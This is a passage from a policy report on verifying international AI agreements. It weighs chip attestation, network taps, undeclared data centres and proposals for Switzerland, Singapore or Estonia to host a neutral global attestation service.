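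Baker and colleagues think the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand such a state. Chip companies have reason to put speed ahead of security, and fixing a flaw in the silicon usually means replacing the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. The paper still includes on-chip security as one of its layers because no outside device can observe a chip's work as closely. It also describes how chips might help with completeness, by using permanent, tamper-evident start-up software to count every job so that the state could not delete a record unnoticed. An ordinary TEE does not do this, and the idea depends on a kind of secure chip that does not yet exist.

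They also disagree about inspecting the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample apart, layer by layer, and comparing it with the published design. Harack and colleagues object that this destroys the chips and does not prove that the others are identical. Whether sampling is enough depends on how many chips a state must alter to cheat. A sample will probably include at least one of thousands of altered chips, but it will probably miss a single altered chip, which could be enough to leak the secrets of a whole facility.

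Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Each state would instead trust its own simple devices, and both would need to inspect only parts that contain no logic, such as optical splitters. Gloria Z, by contrast, wants open chip designs that everyone can examine.

Cankaya has the stronger argument for an agreement in the next few years, because the proposed design does not require either state to trust the other's processors. But the design is untested as a whole. Nobody has yet built the hard-wired filter it needs to remove hidden signals from network traffic, or settled how to install the taps or power them securely. Deployment within weeks or months is a design requirement, not a forecast. Baker and colleagues also caution that taps far from the chips capture too little to be an independent guarantee, so the design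 depends heavily on recomputation. Monitoring training would require either a tap around the whole training cluster or taps on its fastest internal links.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

A state could also comply at every declared site and train the forbidden model somewhere else. Attestation, taps and meters cannot reveal a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction and inspecting random samples to confirm where they are. This would be difficult for chips already sold. Satellite images can help find large buildings, and Harack and colleagues add that electricity grid data may reveal a large undeclared user.

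People who work on a secret project may also report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff or the people who built the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office guarded by the inspecting state, so that a visit does not identify anyone as a whistleblower. This needs no new technology, but a small, loyal and closely watched team might still keep the secret. AI that automates more of the research would let a state use a smaller team.

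## Proposals for a neutral country to host global attestation services

Rival states that distrust each other's verifiers could ask a neutral country to host one for both. Ordinary businesses might want the same thing. Suppose the bookkeeping firm is in Italy, its bank is in Brazil and one of its suppliers is in India. If all three used an American chip maker's attestation service, they would depend on a company that has to obey American law. A few proposals would instead rely on Switzerland's reputation for neutrality.

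### Who has proposed it

The closest proposal to a neutral country hosting global attestation services is one sentence in ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). In spring 2026, two Swiss organisations collected suggestions for the international AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027, and the report summarises 55 written submissions without linking comments to names. One submission proposed remote attestation protocols for AI agents and suggested that Switzerland use its neutrality to provide attestation services for confidential AI worldwide. The summary gives no design, budget or legal form for this service, and none of its 15 recommendations takes up the idea. The nearest recommendation is a toolkit of audit formats and transparency templates.

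Other proposals are more detailed but concern different services. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a data centre, possibly in a neutral country, where rival states could repeat samples of each other's AI work. Even in a neutral country, the states would need confidence that no company in the chip supply chain, from NVIDIA to the memory maker Micron, had built in a weakness, which might take years of joint work to establish. Harack and colleagues rely less on a host's neutrality, because in their design the rival states build and guard the site together.

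### Gretzinger's trust layer

Julian Gretzinger makes the fullest case for a Swiss institution in *The Trust Layer* (2026). He argues that Europe cannot catch up in building the most powerful AI models and should instead supply an institution that parties who distrust each other can use. As evidence of demand, he cites Microsoft's legal director in France, who told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that no contract could guarantee the protection of French public data from American legal orders, even in French data centres.

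The institution would have three parts:

- Its governance would be in Switzerland. Member states would own it, perhaps together with regulated private companies, and no member, bloc or host could change its charter alone.
- Its computers would be in the European Union, near hydroelectric, nuclear and solar power.
- Its leverage would come from the European market of 450 million consumers. Companies would have a reason to meet its standards if they had to do so to sell there.

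The first service would run advanced AI models. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would load its weights into TEEs on computers operated by the institution's host. The host could not copy the weights, and the company could not see who was using the model or what they asked. The company could no longer cut off a country on its own, because withdrawal would have to follow a charter it had signed.

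That promise depends on who controls key release. If the model's owner runs the key broker, the owner can end the service, whatever the charter requires, by withholding the key to the weights the next time a TEE restarts. The institution would therefore have to run the broker itself, and the owner would have to give up the power to withdraw a model that proved dangerous. Gretzinger does not explain how he would persuade a company to accept this.

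He presents the division into three parts as a safeguard because no part could take over the others. However, the EU would control two of them, the data centres and the market, so it could order the computers to stop and close its market to anyone who objected. Swiss participation in European computing projects is also not assured. When the EU planned a research initiative nicknamed "CERN for AI", a Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international news site, that the initiative was normally for EU countries.

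An attestation service needs far less than this. In Markus Rudy's tests, checking the evidence from an Intel TDX machine took about 0.34 seconds. Even if each check fully occupied one processor core for that time, ten million checks a day would need only

10,000,000 × 0.34 / 86,400 ≈ 39 cores,

which one large server can provide. Some submissions to ICT4Peace complained that Switzerland has no production-grade GPU computing certified for private or regulated work. That is a serious obstacle to hosting large models in Switzerland, but not to hosting a verifier.

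### Certification and digital embassies

The Trustless Computing Certification Body Initiative (2024) proposes an intergovernmental organisation to develop and certify secure devices, including a thin mobile device for diplomats and control systems for advanced AI. Its organisers reported interest from nine states and three intergovernmental organisations, and planned to ask founding partners for an average of 2 million Swiss francs each.

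A certificate of this kind records that experts have examined a design and its supply chain. It does not show what a particular machine has loaded today, so the bookkeeping firm would still need attestation. A verifier could combine the two by requiring that attestation evidence come from certified hardware.

To stay neutral, the initiative will hold any applications from the United States, China and Israel until all three have applied. This would prevent one of them from shaping the organisation before the others join, though any of the three could keep the other two out by never applying. The initiative also plans to give authorities lawful access to protected communications through a procedure that people must carry out in person. This may deter states that fear espionage from joining.

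A digital embassy is computing space in a host country where a guest country's own law governs its data. Estonia agreed in 2017 to keep copies of essential government records in Luxembourg, and Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) offers a general framework for such arrangements. A host can sign a treaty with each guest, as Luxembourg did, or pass a law that lets foreign law apply in designated data centres, as Bahrain did. A law is quicker, but the host's legislature can repeal it without asking the guest.

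Switzerland wants to host digital embassies. At Davos in January 2026, Alexandre Fasel, state secretary at the Swiss foreign ministry, cited the country's neutrality, stability and scientific expertise as its strengths. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he expects hosts to compete for guests, and that Switzerland could offer access to Apertus, its open language model, and to a supercomputer in Lugano. He compared the planned framework with the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects ordinary embassies.

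A digital embassy lets one guest state control its own data, whereas a global attestation service has to convince outsiders that no single state controls it. If Estonia ran a verifier in its Luxembourg premises, a Brazilian bank using it would have to trust Estonia. The useful part of the digital embassy model is the host's promise not to enter the premises or interfere. Digital embassies could also become customers of an attestation service. The World Economic Forum recommends confidential computing for their sensitive data, and a guest state would want to check the machines remotely.

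| Proposal | What the institution would do | Whether it would check evidence from running machines |
|---|---|---|
| Submission to ICT4Peace | Provide attestation services for confidential AI | Yes, but without a published design |
| Gretzinger's trust layer | Host AI models, and later other shared services | Yes, as part of hosting |
| Trustless Computing Certification Body | Develop and certify secure devices and control systems | No, it would certify systems |
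| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Repeat samples of AI work in a trusted data centre | No, it would compare results |
| Digital embassies | Keep a guest country's data and computing under its own law | No, but guests could use attestation |

### What a host would have to supply

Gretzinger leaves most of the technical design open. The failures of earlier trust services, and the attacks on TEEs, suggest what a host and its partners would need to provide:

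1. Legal immunity. The host's police and courts should have no power to seize the signing keys or order a false result. In Switzerland, the Host State Act governs such privileges, according to the Swiss government's *Privileges and immunities*. It covers intergovernmental organisations and similar bodies, so an ordinary company would not qualify. Immunity would also make it harder for the bookkeeping firm to sue over a false result. The service should therefore accept binding arbitration and keep a fund for claims.
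2. A charter that no member can change alone. It should protect the basic rules without slowing down urgent technical decisions. If every member had to agree before the service raised its minimum firmware version, one member could keep a known flaw open.
3. Published verifier software. With a reproducible build and a transparency log, anyone who has the evidence can repeat the check and compare the result.
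4. Shared signing keys. Cryptographers can divide a private key among several holders so that a set number of them must take part in each signature and nobody ever has the whole key. The holders should be in different countries.
5. Support for several chip makers. Otherwise one company's flaw, or one government's order to that company, could make all the results worthless.
6. A rule for withdrawal of service. The charter should state the grounds for excluding a user, who decides, how much notice the user gets and where the user can appeal. Rejecting a machine with outdated firmware is a technical decision. Excluding every machine in a country is a political one and needs a stricter procedure.

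Shared keys involve the same trade-off as a vote among verifiers. If there are n holders and k of them must sign, an attacker needs to control k holders to forge a result, but can stop the service by controlling

n − k + 1.

If three of five key holders must sign each result, three dishonest holders could forge a result, and any three could block one. If the service required four signatures, forgery would take four dishonest holders, but any two could block every result. Each holder should also run the verifier before signing, rather than sign whatever a central computer sends.

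The host's neutrality matters less when the software is published and the evidence is public. It still matters when the evidence is confidential, or when someone has to judge which hardware flaws are acceptable or decide whether to keep serving a country that the host's allies want to punish.

### The Bank for International Settlements, CERN and the Red Cross

Gretzinger chose Switzerland because it hosts three institutions he takes as models. Central banks founded the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel together and use it because none of them controls it. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gave its members a machine that none could afford alone, and scientists from mutually hostile countries work there. Warring armies trust the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He thinks the new institution needs the qualities of all three.

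Two recent decisions weaken the comparison. The BIS suspended the Russian central bank's access to its services in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. CERN's member states ended the laboratory's cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024. Both decisions show that an institution run by its members can exclude a country when enough members want to.

The ICRC continued to work with both sides in Ukraine, but states do not govern it. It is a private association under Swiss law, run by an assembly of Swiss citizens who choose their own successors. The model with the strongest claim to neutrality therefore lacks the member control that Gretzinger wants. An attestation service might do better to copy the ICRC by giving states a right to inspect it but no vote on whom it serves.

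Neutral status does not deter every attacker. In January 2022, the ICRC disclosed that hackers had accessed personal data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, stored on servers at a Swiss contractor. Immunity restricts what the host government can do, but the service would still need strong security against everyone else.

### Crypto AG, SWIFT and Proton

The strongest warning about Swiss neutrality is Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell weakened machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service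 had known about the foreign owners since 1993.

Many governments bought Crypto AG's encryption machines partly because the company was Swiss. They could not see who owned it and had no practical way to confirm that the encryption was sound. A modern attestation service could let governments check more for themselves, through published code, reproducible builds and key holders in several countries. But the chips would still be hard to inspect, and a hidden weakness in them would have the same effect as the one in Crypto AG's machines.

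SWIFT, a member-owned Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is a different kind of warning because nobody had to infiltrate it. In 2022 it excluded several Russian banks to comply with EU sanctions. Gretzinger considers the exclusion defensible but thinks it showed every government that someone controlled the supposedly neutral network. The search for alternatives began earlier than he says. He dates it to the week of the exclusion, but SWIFT had already disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, and Russia started building its own system in 2014.

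One proposal is to write neutrality into the service's charter so firmly that no member or host can override it. A charter alone would not have helped SWIFT, which had to obey the law of the place where it was based. The host would also have to promise in a treaty that its sanctions do not apply to the service. The host could still break the treaty, so the service would need key holders and backup computers in other countries.

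Swiss law can change in ways that worry privacy companies such as Proton, an encrypted email company in Geneva. Swissinfo reports that Proton put the servers for its AI assistant, Lumo, in Germany and is developing facilities in Norway for 100 million francs. Proton's director, Andy Yen, said proposed surveillance rules would force Swiss companies to spy on their users. His claim comes from a company campaigning against the proposal, but its investment abroad suggests that it took the risk seriously.

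Applied to an attestation service, such rules could reveal which bank had checked which agent and when. An international organisation with immunity would have protection that Proton lacks. The case is therefore a stronger argument against a private Swiss attestation company than against a chartered one.

### American export controls and chip makers' keys

Gretzinger believes American export law is the greatest obstacle. The law applies to organisations and their relationships, so putting a model in a TEE does not avoid it. He expects an institution serving both the American and Chinese spheres would have to close on its first day. He therefore proposes that the institution initially serve only democratic countries, where it would protect allies from each other and companies from their suppliers.

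He concedes that this makes it "allied infrastructure with a neutral charter", but argues that the limit is temporary. The BIS was set up to handle German reparations from the First World War, and CERN began as a Western European project. Both later admitted a wider range of countries. The charter should allow the new institution to do the same when the law permits.

The narrower version could help the firm in Italy and its bank in Brazil, but it would be of little use for an agreement between the United States and China, because Chinese inspectors would have no reason to accept results from an institution that excludes China. One submission to ICT4Peace recommended instead that Switzerland actively engage China, arguing that neutrality is credible only if it extends to both sides.

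Export controls are a bigger problem for hosting models than for attestation. Hosting means keeping valuable American weights on advanced American chips. A verifier only reads signed reports, and American export rules largely exempt published software, so an attestation service could probably accept more countries from the start than a model host. American sanctions might still bar some of its suppliers from dealing with particular users.

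The chip makers' root keys are harder to avoid, because someone with one could forge evidence that even an honest Swiss verifier would approve. Intel and AMD, which dominate the market for confidential virtual machines, are American companies under American jurisdiction, as Gretzinger says. He also describes Arm as American, but it is British. The maker of each chip supplies the root key for Arm's confidential virtual machines, so a manufacturer outside the United States could provide one.

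He suggests using chips from several makers and several layers of defence until open hardware is ready. He expects TEEs based on RISC-V, an open processor design, to take another five to seven years. But in the meantime, requiring evidence from both an Intel and an AMD chip would not protect users from a secret American order to both companies.

Requiring matching evidence from an American and a Chinese chip would make a result harder to subvert, because neither government could forge it alone. Baker and colleagues include Huawei among the companies that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. Because both chips would hold the same data, this would suit a log of treaty checks better than secret model weights. Baker and colleagues also think it may be possible to revoke a distrusted chip maker's keys and let a chosen verifier approve software instead. A neutral institution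 could be that verifier, but it would still have to rule out weaknesses in the chip itself.

### Switzerland's position at the end of 2026

On 27 September 2026, Switzerland voted on an initiative to write "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. It would have banned sanctions against countries at war, except United Nations sanctions and measures to stop others from evading them. It would also have restricted cooperation with military alliances. Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026) reports that 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected it. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland would remain neutral and continue to decide on economic sanctions case by case, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

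Gretzinger wrote before the vote that its outcome would affect whether Switzerland could host a new institution. The result leaves the government free to cooperate closely with the EU, which his plan requires. It also means a country in conflict with the EU cannot count on Switzerland to stay out of the conflict. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* notes that Switzerland largely adopted the EU's sanctions after Russia attacked Ukraine. A Russian user of a Swiss attestation service would want a written exemption from any future sanctions.

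Marco Roscini, a professor of international law, explains in Swissinfo's *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* that the law of neutrality also applies to computer systems. If China and the United States were at war, Switzerland would have to take feasible steps to stop either from using such systems on its territory for hostilities. An attestation service that approved military AI agents might fall under this duty. However, the Hague Convention of 1907 lets neutral countries keep their telegraph lines open to countries at war, as long as they treat both sides alike. Nobody has settled which rule would apply to attestation, so the service's founding treaty should address it.

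In *Confidential computing* (2025), Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the defence ministry, recommends the technology for security-critical applications wherever it is possible and affordable. The centre accepts that trust moves to the chip maker, but considers secret cooperation between a chip maker and a cloud provider extremely difficult in practice. In May 2025, before WireTap and TEE.fail were published, it also described many known attacks as still theoretical.

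Two Swiss government initiatives come close to the idea of a neutral host, but neither includes a global attestation service. The government made "digital host state" a priority for 2026, by which it means better security, data centres and cloud services for the international organisations in Geneva. It also has a working group to examine how international law could protect official data from other states.

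The AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, whose theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", would be an obvious place to propose a global attestation service hosted by a neutral country. The Swiss government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from the Swiss communications office, invites governments, companies and researchers to preparatory events but does not mention attestation.

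The Swiss government has modest ambitions for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* puts the budget at about 6 million francs and reports that there will be no meeting of heads of state and government. Communications minister Albert Rösti wants only "minimal" global rules, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*. But he expects the industry to need a certification scheme for companies, and attestation could supply some of the evidence for one.

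No government appears to have adopted the idea of a neutral global attestation service. Gretzinger does not expect one to do so soon and thinks it will take a crisis, such as a country losing access to AI services it depends on. Until then, he recommends drafting the charter, publishing technical standards and running pilots under temporary rules. He also accepts that the institution may grow out of agreements between two or a few countries. An attestation pilot of this kind would be inexpensive. Switzerland and one partner could publish a verifier, use it to check a few public-sector agents and let outsiders repeat the results.

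### Singapore and Estonia as hosts

| | Switzerland | Singapore | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | None | No formal military alliance | EU and NATO |
| Response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Adopted most EU sanctions | Imposed narrower sanctions of its own | Applies all EU sanctions |
| Main advantage | Long experience of hosting international organisations | Close ties with both the United States and China | Long experience of running national digital identity |
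| Main weakness | Crypto AG, and pressure to follow EU sanctions | Heavy use of commercial cloud companies | No claim to neutrality towards Russia |

Singapore might be more acceptable than Switzerland for a service that both American and Chinese companies use. It is outside the EU and is already a major centre for international arbitration, which would help with disputes over false results. But the World Economic Forum reports that more than 70% of eligible Singaporean government systems run on a commercial cloud. If an attestation service there used an American cloud company, the US government could put pressure on that company. To avoid this, the verifier would need its own machines, which would be affordable because verification requires little computing.

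Estonia, which plans identity codes for AI agents, has practical experience with digital trust services. In 2017, researchers found that a flaw in the chips on about 750,000 Estonian identity cards could let attackers work out the cards' private keys. Estonia suspended the cards' certificates and had cardholders renew them online or in person. An attestation service would have to handle a similar emergency if someone broke the security of a widely used processor.

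EU membership would also help an Estonian service with European customers. Estonia could put its operator on the official list of qualified trust services for electronic seals, which courts throughout the EU recognise. A Swiss or Singaporean operator could get the same status only if the EU recognised its country's services as equivalent. However, Estonia's NATO membership would probably rule out the service for users in Russia or China.

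The three countries could share the work, with each holding part of the signing key. For the bookkeeping firm, requiring any two of them to sign would probably be enough to prevent a single government from forging a result. The same rule is riskier for a user who fears EU sanctions, because Estonia has to apply them and Switzerland often does. If both refused to sign, the third country could not sign alone and the user would have no service.
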